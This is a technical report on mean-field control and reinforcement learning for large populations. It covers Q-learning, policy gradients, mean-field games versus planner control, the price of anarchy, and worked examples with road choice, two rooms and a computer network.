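# Mean-field control and reinforcement learning: optimising a policy that changes the population it faces

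## Background: learning in a fixed environment, and describing a large population

Mean-field control is the problem of choosing one policy for a very large population of interacting agents so that the population does as well as possible on average. A policy is a rule that assigns actions to situations, and the agents might be cars in a city or computers on a network under attack. The subject combines two older ones: reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error from the rewards that actions bring, and mean-field theory, which comes from physics and describes a huge number of similar interacting things by their distribution alone. They are hard to combine because the usual methods of reinforcement learning assume an environment with fixed rules, whereas in a population that shares a policy, most of each agent's environment consists of other agents following that policy.

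Engineers and economists tend to maximise a reward, while mathematicians tend to minimise a cost. In their monograph *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning*, Carmona and Laurière (2026) mostly minimise costs and note that the two conventions are equivalent. In this report, agents maximise rewards, and a cost is a negative reward.

### One agent in a fixed environment

The standard model of a single agent is the Markov decision process. At each time step the agent is in some state x, say a cell of a maze, and takes an action a. It receives a reward r(x, a) and moves to a new state x′ with probability p(x′ | x, a). The function p is the transition kernel. "Markov" means that only the current state and action affect these probabilities, and not the route by which the agent arrived. A policy π sets, for each state, a probability π(a | x) for each action. The agent wants a policy that makes the expected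 value of

r(x(0), a(0)) + γ r(x(1), a(1)) + γ² r(x(2), a(2)) + …

as large as possible. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Two functions help in the search for such a policy. The value function V(x) of a policy is the expected discounted total for an agent that starts in x and follows the policy from then on. The Q-function Q(x, a) is the expected total for an agent that starts in x, takes action a first, whatever the policy would have chosen, and only then follows the policy. The most useful Q-function is that of an optimal policy, because an agent that knows it can act optimally by picking the action with the highest Q in each state. It is the solution of Bellman's equation, which Laurière, Perrin and colleagues (2024), in *Learning in Mean Field Games*, a survey, write in essentially this form:

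Q(x, a) = r(x, a) + γ Σ p(x′ | x, a) max Q(x′, a′)

The sum runs over the possible next states x′, and the maximum over the next actions a′. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action.

In a small example from Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), three cells lie in a column with an exit at each end. The agent moves up or down, and only the lower exit gives a reward, which is 1. For γ = 0.9, moving down is worth 1 from the lowest cell, 0.9 from the middle one and 0.81 from the top one. Moving up from the middle is worth 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, since the agent then has to come back down. In the middle cell, both actions have the same value if γ = 0, because neither gives an immediate reward, and also if γ = 1, because a detour doesn't reduce the return.

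Someone who knows p and r can solve Bellman's equation by iteration. They start with any guess for Q, substitute it into the right-hand side, take the result as the new guess, and repeat. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so for γ = 0.9, 44 sweeps are enough to bring the error below a hundredth of its starting size. This argument works only if p and r are the same in every sweep.

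Usually the agent knows neither function and can only watch what happens. Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, replaces the average over next states by the one next state that actually occurred. After a step from x to x′ by action a, with reward r, the agent makes the update

Q(x, a) ← Q(x, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(x′, a′) − Q(x, a) ]

The bracket is the gap between the old estimate and a new one, and the learning rate η sets how much of the gap to close. In the earlier column of cells, with all entries at zero and η = 1, an agent walks straight down from the top. After the first walk, the value of moving down from the lowest cell is 1. After the second, the value for the middle cell is 0.9, and after the third, the value for the top cell is 0.81, so each walk carries the reward's effect one cell further up.

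Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that the table converges to the optimal Q-function under certain conditions, mainly that the agent keeps trying every action in every state and that the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. A common way to meet the first condition is to take a random action with some small probability ε and otherwise the action with the highest estimated value. Q-learning can also use old data, because a transition recorded under a much worse policy is as good a sample of p(x′ | x, a) as a new one.

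Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, without a Q-function. Suppose the policy depends on a list of numbers θ, such as the weights of a neural network, and write it π(a | x; θ). The task is to find the gradient of the expected total reward J(θ), the direction in which a small change of θ raises J fastest. A short calculation shows how to do this without knowing p, even though θ affects the actions, which affect the states and everything afterwards.

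The probability of a whole trajectory is a product: the probability of the starting state, times π(a(0) | x(0); θ), times p(x(1) | x(0), a(0)), times π(a(1) | x(1); θ), and so on. The logarithm turns this product into a sum. Differentiating the sum with respect to θ leaves only the terms in which θ occurs, so every p drops out. Because the derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm, the result is

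∇J(θ) = E[ R × Σ ∇ log π(a(t) | x(t); θ) ]

where R is the total reward of the trajectory and the sum runs over its time steps. The agent can estimate the right-hand side by running its policy many times and averaging. The quantity ∇ log π goes by the name of score, so this is the score-function gradient, and the algorithm built on it is REINFORCE. In effect, it makes the actions in well-paid trajectories more likely.

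We can check the formula in a one-step case. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, and the agent picks the rewarded action with probability q = e^θ / (1 + e^θ). The score of the rewarded action is 1 − q. The formula averages reward times score, which gives q(1 − q), the derivative of the expected reward q with respect to θ. Meunier, Pham and Reisinger (2026) point out in *Model-free policy gradient for discrete-time mean-field control* that for a single agent the score term is the whole gradient.

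All these methods assume that the kernel and the reward do not depend on the policy the agent is learning. As the policy improves, the agent visits different states, but the consequences of taking action a in state x stay the same. The sweeps of Bellman's equation therefore converge to a fixed target, and Q-learning can mix old samples with new ones. REINFORCE also relies on this assumption, because p and r drop out of the derivative only if they do not depend on θ.

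### Many agents at once

When N agents share one environment, the actions of each can affect the rewards and transitions of the others. The direct approach is to treat them as a single agent whose action is the list of all their actions. If each agent has k actions, there are k^N such lists, or joint actions, and a table of Q-values needs an entry for each one in every state of the system. With five actions per agent, ten agents have 5^10 = 9,765,625 joint actions, and twenty agents have about 95 trillion. If each agent also has its own state, the number of joint states grows exponentially too. A neural network can replace the table and save memory, but Carmona and Laurière caution that exploring the joint actions may still take a great deal of data and computation.

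Alternatively, each agent can learn by itself and treat the others as part of its environment, which keeps every Q-table small. But the others are learning too, so the consequences of an action in a given state change while the agent tries to estimate them, and the convergence guarantee of Q-learning no longer applies. Carmona and Laurière judge this approach simple to implement but disappointing when the interactions are strong.

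The mean-field idea starts from two properties that many large populations have, at least roughly. The first is that the agents are interchangeable, so swapping any two of them makes no difference to the rest. An agent therefore needs to know only how many others take each action, not which ones. For ten agents with five actions each, this reduces 9,765,625 joint actions to 1,001 possible sets of counts. For a hundred agents, it reduces a seventy-digit number of joint actions to about 4.6 million sets of counts, although the number of sets still grows with the population.

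The other property is that each agent has little influence on the whole. The population distribution μ gives the share of the N agents in each state. One agent that changes its state shifts μ by only 1/N, and in a large population the randomness in individual agents' transitions averages out. The current distribution and the policy therefore determine the next distribution, apart from any shocks that hit all agents together. In the limit of infinitely many agents, the model needs only a representative agent, which interacts with the others only through μ. Its kernel is p(x′ | x, a, μ) and its reward is r(x, a, μ), neither of which depends on N. For real populations, this approximation has an error that typically shrinks like 1/√N.

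Carmona and Laurière use a network of computers as a running example. Each computer is either defended or undefended, and either infected or susceptible, which makes four states. Ten thousand computers have 4^10,000 joint states, but μ is just four numbers that sum to one. The probability that a computer moves from one state to another depends on μ, so in this example the population affects the kernel.

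It can also enter through the reward. Laurière and colleagues describe people who choose where to put their towels on a beach. Each of them wants to be near the ice-cream stall but away from the crowd, and the reward for position a is minus the distance to the stall, minus the logarithm of the density of people at a. Twice the density lowers the reward by about 0.69, no matter who the additional people are. (In this example the distribution that matters is one of actions. Some models use the joint distribution of states and actions.)

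Describing a population by a distribution discards the agents' identities, which matter when there are few agents or strong ties between particular pairs. This makes it a poor fit for a team of five robots with five different jobs, for example. Where the ties are sparse, other methods keep the identities and take advantage of each agent having few neighbours.

### From gas molecules to learning agents

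The idea of describing a large population by its distribution is much older than reinforcement learning. Physicists used it for systems with too many identical particles to track individually. The dissertation *Markov Transitions and the Propagation of Chaos* traces the central concept, propagation of chaos, to Mark Kac's probabilistic models of gases. "Chaos" means independence. If the particles start out independent of one another, then in a very large system any few of them remain almost independent, even though all of them interact. So it is enough to follow one typical particle and the distribution it shares with the rest.

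In 1966 Henry McKean studied random processes whose rule of motion depends on the distribution of the process itself. The models here derive directly from these processes, which have no actions or objectives. The transition rule p(x′ | x, a, μ) is the discrete-time version with an action added. Mathematicians still study McKean's processes. *On nonlinear Markov processes in the sense of McKean* (Rehmeier and Röckner, 2022) widened the definition and added a large class of new examples.

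In economics, Jovanovic and Rosenthal considered games with very many anonymous players in 1988. Huang, Malhamé and Caines in engineering and Lasry and Lions in mathematics independently developed the theory of mean-field games in 2006 and 2007. In a mean-field game each player pursues its own interest, while in mean-field control a planner chooses for everyone. The classical approach to both is to solve a pair of coupled equations. One runs forward in time and describes the population, and the other runs backward and describes the value to a representative agent. Solving them numerically requires full knowledge of the model, and according to Laurière and colleagues the usual methods work very well in small dimensions but generally not in large ones.

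That limitation is much of the reason for using reinforcement learning, which needs only samples. There was some earlier work, but the literature began to grow quickly around 2019, first on games and soon on control as well. Most of the work on control learns values, as Q-learning does. Policy-gradient methods developed more slowly because the derivation of REINFORCE relies on p and r dropping out of the gradient, which they no longer do once they contain μ and μ depends on θ. In January 2026 Meunier and colleagues presented what they call the first policy-gradient algorithm for mean-field control in discrete time. That claim is slightly overstated, since they cite earlier work on the special case of linear dynamics with quadratic costs, but their algorithm covers general models with finitely many states and learns from simulated trajectories alone. By October, Jamal, Hafsi and Pham (2026)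 had presented a version for continuous states in *Randomized Transport Maps for Model-Free Policy-Gradient Mean-Field Control*.

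## How the policy changes the population, and the three problems this creates

When one agent in a large population changes its behaviour, the population distribution μ stays practically the same, but when all the agents adopt a new policy, μ changes, and so do each agent's rewards and transitions.

### One time step of the population

At some time step, a share μ(x) of the agents is in state x. The decision rule h gives the probability h(a | x) that an agent in x takes action a, so in an infinite population a share μ(x) h(a | x) is in x and takes a. Of these agents, the fraction p(x′ | x, a, μ) moves to x′. Adding them up gives the next population distribution:

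Φ(μ, h)(x′) = Σ μ(x) h(a | x) p(x′ | x, a, μ)

The average reward in the same step is

r(μ, h) = Σ μ(x) h(a | x) r(x, a, μ)

Both sums run over all states x and actions a. The next step starts from Φ(μ, h), which replaces μ in p and r.

Gu, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Mean-Field Controls with Q-learning for Cooperative MARL*, derive both formulas in a slightly more general form, in which p and r may also depend on the share of agents taking each action. They show that a representative agent's expected total reward is

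r(μ(0), h(0)) + γ r(μ(1), h(1)) + γ² r(μ(2), h(2)) + …

This sum contains no expectation, because the population as a whole does not move at random unless shocks hit all agents at once.

A simplified version of the computer network shows how this works. Suppose a computer is either infected or healthy, so that the infected share i describes the whole population. An infected computer recovers with probability 0.2 per step. A healthy one becomes infected with probability i, unless it defends itself, which keeps it safe for that step. If healthy computers defend themselves with probability d, the next infected share is

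0.8 i + (1 − i)(1 − d) i

If no computer defends itself, the infected share rises from i = 0.5 to 0.65 and then to 0.75. With d = 0.5, it rises only to 0.525 and then to 0.54. In each step, infection reduces a computer's reward by 1 and defence reduces it by 0.2. Defence therefore lowers the average reward in the first step, from −0.50 to −0.55. In the second step it raises the average from −0.65 to −0.57, because defence in the first step kept more of the population uninfected.

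The interaction comes from the product of i and 1 − i. Suppose two separate networks are the same size, one fully infected and one clean, so the overall infected share is 0.5. After a step without defence, their infected shares are 0.8 and 0, or 0.4 overall. If the networks are connected before that step, the overall share rises to 0.65 instead. Without interaction, connecting them would make no difference.

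### Two channels: rewards and transitions

The population can affect an agent's transitions, its rewards, or both. In this small network, only the transitions depend on μ, since the penalty for an infection is 1 however many other computers are infected. In the beach example with the ice-cream stall, only the rewards depend on μ.

Either channel alone breaks the assumption of a fixed environment. Suppose the training data come from a time when half the network was infected, and undefended computers caught the infection half the time. If a policy trained on these data lowers the infected share, the data then overstate the risk. Similarly, the best spot on an empty beach is no longer the best once it has been recommended to everybody. Bellman's equation contains both r and p, so a change in either one changes the solution to which its sweeps converge.

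The rules of the environment stay the same, because p(x′ | x, a, μ) and r(x, a, μ) are fixed functions. But an agent that records only its own states, actions and rewards does not observe μ, which changes as the shared policy improves. This hardly matters for one agent acting alone, but it becomes a problem when all the others adopt what that agent has learned.

If μ appears in neither p nor r, the agents do not interact. The population's average reward is then an average of single-agent values, and the policy that is best for one agent is best for everyone.

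### Two roads

An example that goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou has only the reward channel and a single time step. Drivers choose between two roads. Road A always takes 1 unit of time. Road B takes θ units, where θ is the share of drivers who use it.

Suppose half the drivers are on each road, so the average cost is 0.75. A learning algorithm that treats θ = 0.5 as a fixed property of the environment calculates that A costs 1 and B costs 0.5, so it recommends B. This is correct for a single driver, as it would be for any θ below 1. But if all drivers follow the recommendation, B costs 1, and the average cost rises from 0.75 to 1 instead of falling to 0.5 as the algorithm predicted.

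With everyone on B, both roads cost 1 and no driver gains by switching. This is the only equilibrium, because for any smaller θ the drivers on A would prefer B. A planner who minimises the average cost solves a different problem. That cost is

(1 − θ) × 1 + θ × θ = 3/4 + (θ − 1/2)²

and it is lowest at θ = 1/2, where it equals 3/4. The planner can achieve this by telling each driver to take B with probability 1/2. No one then pays more than in the equilibrium, and the drivers on B pay only half as much.

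Yet each driver on A could save 1/2 by switching to B. A driver who switches saves 1 − θ but also delays everyone already on B, and these small delays add up to θ. The planner counts both and stops at θ = 1/2, where they are equal. (An ordinary policy gradient contains the saving but not the delay to others.)

### Three problems

These answers belong to three different problems, which also exist for populations that evolve over many steps. Let J(π; μ) be the expected total reward of a representative agent that follows policy π while the population flow is μ = (μ(0), μ(1), ...). Let M(π) be the flow that arises when all agents follow π.

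| Problem | What it holds fixed | What counts as a solution | Two roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning against a frozen population | The population flow μ | A policy π that maximises J(π; μ) | Always B, for any θ below 1 |
| Mean-field game (MFG) | The flow μ while an agent optimises, though μ is itself part of the answer | A pair (π, μ) in which π maximises J(π; μ) and μ = M(π) | θ = 1, cost 1 |
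| Mean-field control (MFC) | Only p, r and the initial distribution | A policy π that maximises J(π; M(π)) | θ = 1/2, cost 3/4 |

If the population is frozen at μ, the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process, and all the standard methods apply. The solution is a best response to μ, but the population may not stay at μ once everyone uses that policy. A mean-field game also requires that it does. The solution of the game, called an equilibrium, is a fixed point and in general does not maximise the average reward. If we alternate between training against a frozen population and updating the population, and this process converges, it converges to an equilibrium.

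In mean-field control, π appears twice in J(π; M(π)) because the policy determines both what the representative agent does and the population that agent faces. The planner cannot choose μ freely, since it must be a flow that some policy produces.

Mean-field games and mean-field control both describe large populations, and neither approximates the other. Bayraktar, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Mean-Field Control*, explain them as different limits. Letting the number of agents N grow gives mean-field control if one controller optimises for all the agents together, and a mean-field game if each agent optimises for itself. Gu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic Programming Principles for Mean-Field Controls with Learning*, associate the control limit with Pareto optimality, where no agent can do better without another doing worse. The choice between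 the two therefore depends on who makes the decisions. An operator who writes the software for a fleet of robots has a control problem, while a city that wants to predict how commuters will react to a new road has a game.

Mean-field control also covers problems with no population at all. Carmona and Laurière give the example of mean-variance investment, in which a single investor wants a high expected wealth but a low variance. Here μ is the probability distribution of the investor's own final wealth, and the reward for ending up with wealth x is

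x − c (x − m)²

where m is the mean of μ and c measures the dislike of risk. Suppose c = 0.1. A certain wealth of 10 is worth 10. If the investor instead ends up with 10 or 20 with equal probability, the mean is 15 and the outcome 10 is worth only 7.5. Its value depends on what else could have happened, and the investor's policy determines that too.

Several planners can also play a game in which each chooses a policy for its own population, and the solution is an equilibrium among them. *Reinforcement Learning for Finite Space Mean-Field Type Games* (Shao, Shen and Laurière, 2025) studies such games.

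### How large the gap can be

The price of anarchy is the usual measure of how much selfish behaviour raises the average cost. *Price of Anarchy for Mean Field Games* (Carmona, Graves and Tan, 2018) defines it as the average cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the average cost at the planner's optimum. It is never below 1. For the two roads it is 1 ÷ (3/4) = 4/3, and Roughgarden and Tardos proved in 2002 that no road network has a higher ratio if the cost of each road is linear in its traffic.

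Steeper costs raise the ratio. If road B costs θ¹⁰ instead of θ, its cost stays near zero until it is nearly full. Selfish drivers still all take it, at a cost of 1 each. The planner keeps 21% of them on road A, which lowers the average cost to 0.28 and raises the ratio to 3.5. As the power increases, the ratio grows without bound. This is consistent with Laurière and colleagues, who expect the price of anarchy to typically rise with the strength of the interactions. *Cities at Play* (2026) also finds an unbounded price of anarchy in a model of how people spread over a city's neighbourhoods. In one of its examples the ratio is (1 + δ)/(2δ), which is about 50 for δ = 0.01 and goes to infinity as δ goes to 0.

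The gap can also be small. *Tracking Control of Optical Beam Transceivers using Mean Field Models* (2023) reports ratios between 1.07 and 1.09 for an engineering model over a one-second horizon. For a system like that, it may not matter much in practice which of the two problems an engineer solves.

The ratio can mislead, however, because it depends on costs the planner cannot change. Suppose both roads start with a bridge that adds 10 to every driver's cost. The average cost is now 11 at equilibrium and 10.75 at the optimum, so the ratio drops from 1.33 to 1.02, although the planner still saves each driver 0.25 on average. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (2025) raises this objection to the standard ratio and proposes an alternative based on the surplus over a meaningful reference point.

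Ratios of rewards can be undefined. Laurière and colleagues describe a prisoner's dilemma for a population, in which a share c of the agents cooperates and the rest defect. Cooperating earns 4c − 1 and defecting earns 4c, so defecting is always better by 1 and everyone defects in equilibrium. The average reward is 3c, which is 0 in equilibrium and 3 if everyone cooperates. The gap is 3, but the ratio of the two averages requires dividing by zero.

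### When the gap vanishes

Cardaliaguet and Rainer (2018), in *On the (in)efficiency of MFG equilibria*, therefore study the difference between the two costs. In their model, agents steer their own movement subject to random noise, and they pay for their effort plus a cost F(x, μ) that depends on their position and on the population. The result depends on the external effect of a position x: how much the total cost to everyone else rises when a few more agents move there. In a model with finitely many positions, this is

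e(x) = Σ μ(y) ∂F(y, μ)/∂μ(x)

where the sum runs over all positions y. They prove that selfish agents can reach the planner's optimum from every starting distribution if and only if, for every μ, the external effect is the same at all positions. In that case an agent's choice of position makes no difference to the others in total, and ignoring them does no harm. On the two roads the condition fails, since the external effect is 0 on road A and θ on road B.

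In the beach example, the equilibrium also maximises the average reward, even though people dislike crowds. Discomfort grows with the logarithm of the density, so the discomfort that one more person adds for each neighbour is inversely proportional to the number of neighbours, and the total added is 1 at every spot. Suppose there are only two spots, one at the stall and one at distance 1. In equilibrium 73% of the people are at the stall, and a planner maximising the average reward would also put 73% there.

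Cardaliaguet and Rainer observe that costs with the structure required for an efficient equilibrium are rare in practice. If F is the same at every position, for example, like air pollution that spreads evenly over a city, selfish agents have no reason to do anything about it. The equilibrium is then efficient from every starting distribution only if the pollution never changes.

They also give bounds on the gap. Let s be the squared external effect, measured relative to its population average and added up over time and positions along the equilibrium. Leaving aside costs at the final time, the gap is at least s²/C and, under additional convexity assumptions, at most C√s, for some constant C ≥ 1 that depends on the model. These bounds are far apart; for s = 0.01, they are 0.0001/C and 0.1C. The upper bound shows that a small external effect means a small gap, but because C depends on the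 model, neither bound is universal like the 4/3 limit for road networks.

Sharper answers exist for linear-quadratic models, in which the state responds linearly to the control and the costs are quadratic. Carmona, Graves and Tan solve a class of them explicitly. Suppose an agent in state x incurs a penalty proportional to (x − s m)², where m is the population average and s is now a fixed number. If the average enters the model only through this penalty and does not start at zero, the gap vanishes only for s = 0 and s = 1. For s = 0, the agents do not interact. For s = 1, a small shift of the average raises the total penalty for agents on one side of it by exactly as much as it lowers the total for those on the other.

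In these models, selfish agents and the planner correct an individual's deviation from the average in the same way. They differ only in how they steer the average. If the average starts at zero, it stays there in both cases, so the gap is zero for every s. Carmona and colleagues also prove that the price of anarchy tends to 1 as the penalty on control becomes very large, because neither the planner nor the selfish agents then steer much.

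*On Social Optima of Non-Cooperative Mean Field Games* (2016) gives a condition under which every equilibrium also solves a convex welfare problem, which helps with computing it. The welfare function need not be the average reward, so the gap can remain even when this condition holds. In the two-road example, the equilibrium minimises (1 − θ) + θ²/2, which counts the delay to others half as much as the planner's cost does.

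### Tolls and free riders

A planner who cannot give orders can change the costs instead. If drivers on road B pay a toll of θ, equal to the delay they cause, the road costs them 2θ in total. They are then indifferent between the roads at θ = 1/2, so the planner's optimum becomes an equilibrium. A toll of θ/2 moves the equilibrium to θ = 2/3 and still achieves eight ninths of the possible saving in travel cost.

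In *From Nash Equilibrium to Social Optimum and vice versa*, Carmona, Dayanıklı and colleagues (2023) extend this idea to mean-field games that run over time. They change the agents' costs so that selfish agents behave exactly as the planner would want. Because a sudden change of costs is often impractical, they also study games in which each agent's cost is a weighted mix of its own cost and the social cost, where the weight can shift gradually.

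Without such incentives, an agent can lower its own cost by deviating from the planner's optimum. Carmona and colleagues call the largest reduction a single agent can achieve this way the price of instability. On the two roads, a driver who follows the planner's rule has an expected cost of 3/4, and one who always takes B has a cost of 1/2, so the price of instability is 1/4. If a share q of the drivers are free riders who always take B, the cost of road B rises to (1 + q)/2, and the drivers who still follow the rule have an average cost of (3 + q)/4. For q = 0.2, these costs are 0.6 for the free riders and 0.8 for the rest. Once more than half of the drivers are free riders, even their cost exceeds the 3/4 that everyone would have expected under the planner's rule.

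## Why the best policy depends on the population, on time and on chance

In an ordinary Markov decision process with discounted rewards and no deadline, an agent can act optimally by taking the same action every time it visits a given state. In mean-field control, such a policy can do many times worse than the optimum. Agents may need to know the population distribution μ, or at least the time. Agents in the same state may also need to take different actions, and because they all share one policy, they can only do so by choosing at random.

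### Three meanings of "non-stationary"

Papers on large populations use the word "non-stationary" for three different things, which have different remedies.

The population distribution μ can drift within an episode, which is a single run of the population from its starting distribution. In the small computer network from earlier, the infected share rises from 0.5 to 0.65 and then to 0.75 if no computer defends itself. A healthy computer faces a higher risk at each step, even though the policy stays the same. A policy can allow for this if its inputs include μ, or the time when that is enough to predict μ.

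μ also drifts between training rounds, which makes data from earlier rounds out of date. In the same network, raising the probability of defence from 0 to 0.5 lowers the infected share after two steps from 0.75 to 0.54. This drift can occur even if μ is constant within every episode, since each new policy can produce a different constant. It ends when training ends, whereas the drift within an episode continues when the agents use the finished policy.

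The word can also describe the policy itself, when the best decision rule changes over time. This happens even to a single agent in a fixed environment if there is a deadline. In the computer network, an infection lowers the reward in the same step, while defending only prevents infection in the next step. Defending in the last step therefore lowers the reward by 0.2 with no benefit. One step earlier, with half the network infected, a healthy computer that doesn't defend has a 50% chance of losing 1, so it is better to defend and lose 0.2.

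*Population-aware Online Mirror Descent for Mean-Field Games by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Laurière and colleagues, 2024) uses time-dependent policies because acting becomes more urgent as less time remains. Carmona and Laurière add that one can always include the time in the state. The policy is then formally the same at every step, but it still takes the time as an input.

### Two rooms

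A small example shows how a policy can do worse when it doesn't depend on μ. A population occupies two rooms, 0 and 1, and the planner wants equal numbers in both. In each time step, every agent either stays or moves to the other room, and moving costs c. After the moves, every agent incurs a penalty of K times the distance between room 0's share and 1/2. We assume c < K, so moving agents out of the fuller room reduces the average penalty by more than the average cost of the moves in the same step.

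If 80% of the agents are in room 0, then 30% of the population should move to room 1. Each agent in room 0 should therefore move with probability 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, and those in room 1 should stay. The average cost per agent is 0.3c, and nobody should move again afterwards. If only 30% of the agents are in room 0, they should stay, and each agent in room 1 should move with probability 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29.

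So the right behaviour for an agent in room 0 depends on how many others are in it. If a room holds a share m > 1/2 of the population, each occupant should move with probability 1 − 1/(2m), and everyone else should stay. The formula gives zero at m = 1/2, so the same rule covers the first step and all later ones. A policy that takes μ as an input therefore doesn't need time as an input here.

Now suppose the policy depends neither on μ nor on the time. The occupants of room 0 move with a fixed probability p₀ and those of room 1 with a fixed probability p₁, which turns a share m in room 0 into

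p₁ + (1 − p₀ − p₁) m

For this to equal 1/2 for every m, the factor in front of m must be zero and p₁ must be 1/2, so both probabilities are 1/2. The rooms are then balanced after one step, but half the population keeps changing rooms forever, at a cost of c/2 per step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the total discounted cost is 5c, compared with 0.3c for the policy that uses μ.

A slower policy can do better. If everyone moves with probability 0.14, the imbalance shrinks by 28% in each step instead of vanishing at once. For K = 2c and a start at 80%, the total is about 2.6c, still almost nine times the optimum.

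### When a timetable is enough

The planner can also use a policy that depends on time instead of μ. If everyone knows that 80% of the agents start in room 0, the planner can have the agents in that room move with probability 0.375 in the first step and have nobody move after that. The cost is 0.3c, the same as for the policy that depends on μ.

This works for any model in which the initial distribution μ(0) is known and no shocks hit all agents together. The equation μ(t+1) = Φ(μ(t), h(t)) is then deterministic. Given a population-dependent policy, the planner can calculate μ(1), μ(2) and so on in advance and list, in order, the decision rule that the policy prescribes at each distribution. A population that follows this list goes through the same distributions and earns the same rewards as under the original policy. Wu and colleagues make the same point about games, where the dependence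 on μ is implicit in the dependence on time if the initial distribution is known.

The timetable can do harm if the population starts out differently than expected. Suppose the planner expects 80% in room 0 but only 30% are there. The timetable still sends 37.5% of them away, which leaves about 19% in room 0, and keeps everyone in place from then on. The table gives the total discounted costs for γ = 0.9.

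| Policy | Start with 80% in room 0 | Start with 30% in room 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of moving depends on μ | 0.3c | 0.2c |
| Timetable for a start at 80% | 0.3c | 0.11c + 3.1K |
| Everyone moves with probability 1/2 in every step | 5c | 5c |
| Nobody ever moves | 3K | 2K |

From the 30% start, the timetable is worse than doing nothing.

### Common noise

Knowing the starting distribution is not enough to predict the population flow if random shocks hit all agents at once. In the computer network of Carmona and Laurière, the strength of the attack can vary in this way. A stronger attack affects every computer, so its effect does not average out in a large network as each computer's own luck does. The population flow is then random even in the limit of infinitely many agents, and μ(t) stands for the distribution given the common shocks so far. *Continuous-time q-learning for mean-field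 control with common noise, part-I* (2026) uses the same conditional distribution in continuous time, where the agents share a Brownian motion, a random path that never stops fluctuating.

Suppose the population is balanced between the two rooms with one step to go. A single coin toss then moves 30% of all agents, either from room 1 to room 0 or the other way. A policy that depends on μ sends 37.5% of the fuller room back, at a cost of 0.3c. A timetable must use the same decision rule for both outcomes. Its best options are to move each agent with probability 1/2, at a cost of c/2, or to move nobody, at a cost of 0.3K, and both cost more than 0.3c. If every agent tossed its own coin instead, equal numbers would go in both directions, μ would not change, and a timetable would be enough.

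Carmona and Laurière compare two kinds of policy for models with common noise:

- An open-loop policy calculates the action probabilities from a record of past random events. The record includes the agent's initial draw, its own shocks, the common shocks and earlier random choices.
- A closed-loop policy uses only the present: the agent's own state, the current μ and, if the planner wishes, a random number that the planner draws and shares with everyone.

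An open-loop policy can do more than a timetable, because its record contains the common shocks. In the coin example, it can have one instruction for heads and another for tails, so it can match the closed-loop policy.

This holds much more generally. Carmona and Laurière prove that every closed-loop policy has an open-loop counterpart with the same value, and vice versa, provided that the next population distribution depends continuously on the current one and on the actions, and that the costs satisfy a weaker form of continuity. Motte and Pham had earlier proved, in a similar model, that the best policies of the two kinds have equal values. The newer result covers all policies, but its proof requires the planner's shared random number, which Motte and Pham's does not.

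The proof constructs a separate open-loop counterpart for each starting distribution, and the two-room example shows why. The optimal first step moves 30% of the population under one starting distribution and 20% under the other. An open-loop policy's record does not include the starting distribution, so the policy moves the same share in both cases and cannot be optimal for both, whereas a single closed-loop policy is.

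For practical purposes, agents don't need to remember the past. An open-loop policy relies on a record that grows with every step, and Carmona and Laurière call such policies problematic to implement. They also prove that if the sets of states and actions are compact, as finite sets are, some closed-loop policy is optimal among all open-loop and closed-loop policies. This policy uses the same rule at every step and doesn't need the shared random number.

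This result depends on the assumption that the common shocks are independent from one step to the next. Suppose instead that a bar on a beach closes and stays closed. The crowd on the beach doesn't show whether the bar is open, at least not at first, so the policy needs that information as a further input. The result also applies to problems without a deadline; with one, the policy generally needs the time as an input too.

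### Why agents may have to randomise

The optimal policy for the two rooms treats agents in the same room alike, but some of them move and others stay. In an ordinary Markov decision process, there is never a need for this. If an agent in state x takes action a with probability h(a | x) and acts optimally afterwards, its expected total reward is

Σ h(a | x) Q(x, a)

The expected value of a mixture of actions is a weighted average of their Q-values, so it can't exceed the largest Q-value. Always taking the action with the highest Q-value is therefore at least as good as any mixture.

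In mean-field control, the probabilities h(a | x) also change the population, so the average reward is no longer a weighted average of fixed numbers. Take the start with 80% in room 0 and suppose its occupants move with probability p while the others stay. The first step costs

K |0.3 − 0.8p| + 0.8pc

This is 0.3K at p = 0 and 0.5K + 0.8c at p = 1, but only 0.3c at p = 0.375.

Without randomisation, everyone in a room does the same thing, so the planner can leave the groups of 80% and 20% where they are, swap them or merge them, but cannot split either. Room 0's share can only be 0.8, 0.2, 0 or 1, however many steps the planner has. The best option is to move nobody, and at 3K its cost is more than ten times the optimum.

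The agents also have to draw their random numbers independently. Suppose the planner draws one number for all the occupants of room 0 and moves either all of them, with probability 0.375, or none. The room then holds either nobody or 80% of the population. Its expected distance from 1/2 is 0.375 × 0.5 + 0.625 × 0.3 = 0.375, which is worse than the initial 0.3.

This explains why Carmona and Laurière's optimal policy can do without the planner's random number, although individual agents may still need theirs. The planner sets the probability at 0.375, and the agents' independent draws turn it into a fixed share of the population. Carmona and Laurière still recommend shared random numbers during training, so that the planner can try different decision rules on the whole population.

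A planner with a list of all the agents could order a particular 30% of them to move, but a shared policy cannot tell two agents in the same room apart, so it must randomise to move only some of them. For the same reason, the planner in the two-road example had to tell each driver to take road B with probability 1/2. Randomisation is unnecessary in some other models with strong interactions, such as linear-quadratic models, where the optimal action is a fixed linear function of the agent's own state and the population's mean, given the common shocks.

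### Training policies that depend on the population

Most experiments with population-dependent policies since 2024 concern mean-field games, in which agents are selfish. The same reasons for using μ apply, but the solutions can differ. In the two rooms, the penalty is the same for everyone, so a selfish agent would only lose c by moving. In equilibrium nobody moves, and that policy doesn't need μ, a clock or random numbers. Experiments on games can therefore show how to train a policy with μ as an input, but they do not measure how much a planner would gain from such a policy.

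A master policy is an equilibrium policy from every starting distribution. Perrin and colleagues introduced the idea in 2022. In *Population-aware Online Mirror Descent for Mean-Field Games with Common Noise*, Wu, Laurière and colleagues (2025) train one neural network to learn such a policy. In each round, they run the current policy from several starting distributions and freeze the resulting population flows. They then train a Q-network whose inputs are the time step, the agent's state, the population distribution μ and the action. The next policy favours actions with a high sum of Q-values over all rounds so far, and a mathematical shortcut lets a single network represent this sum.

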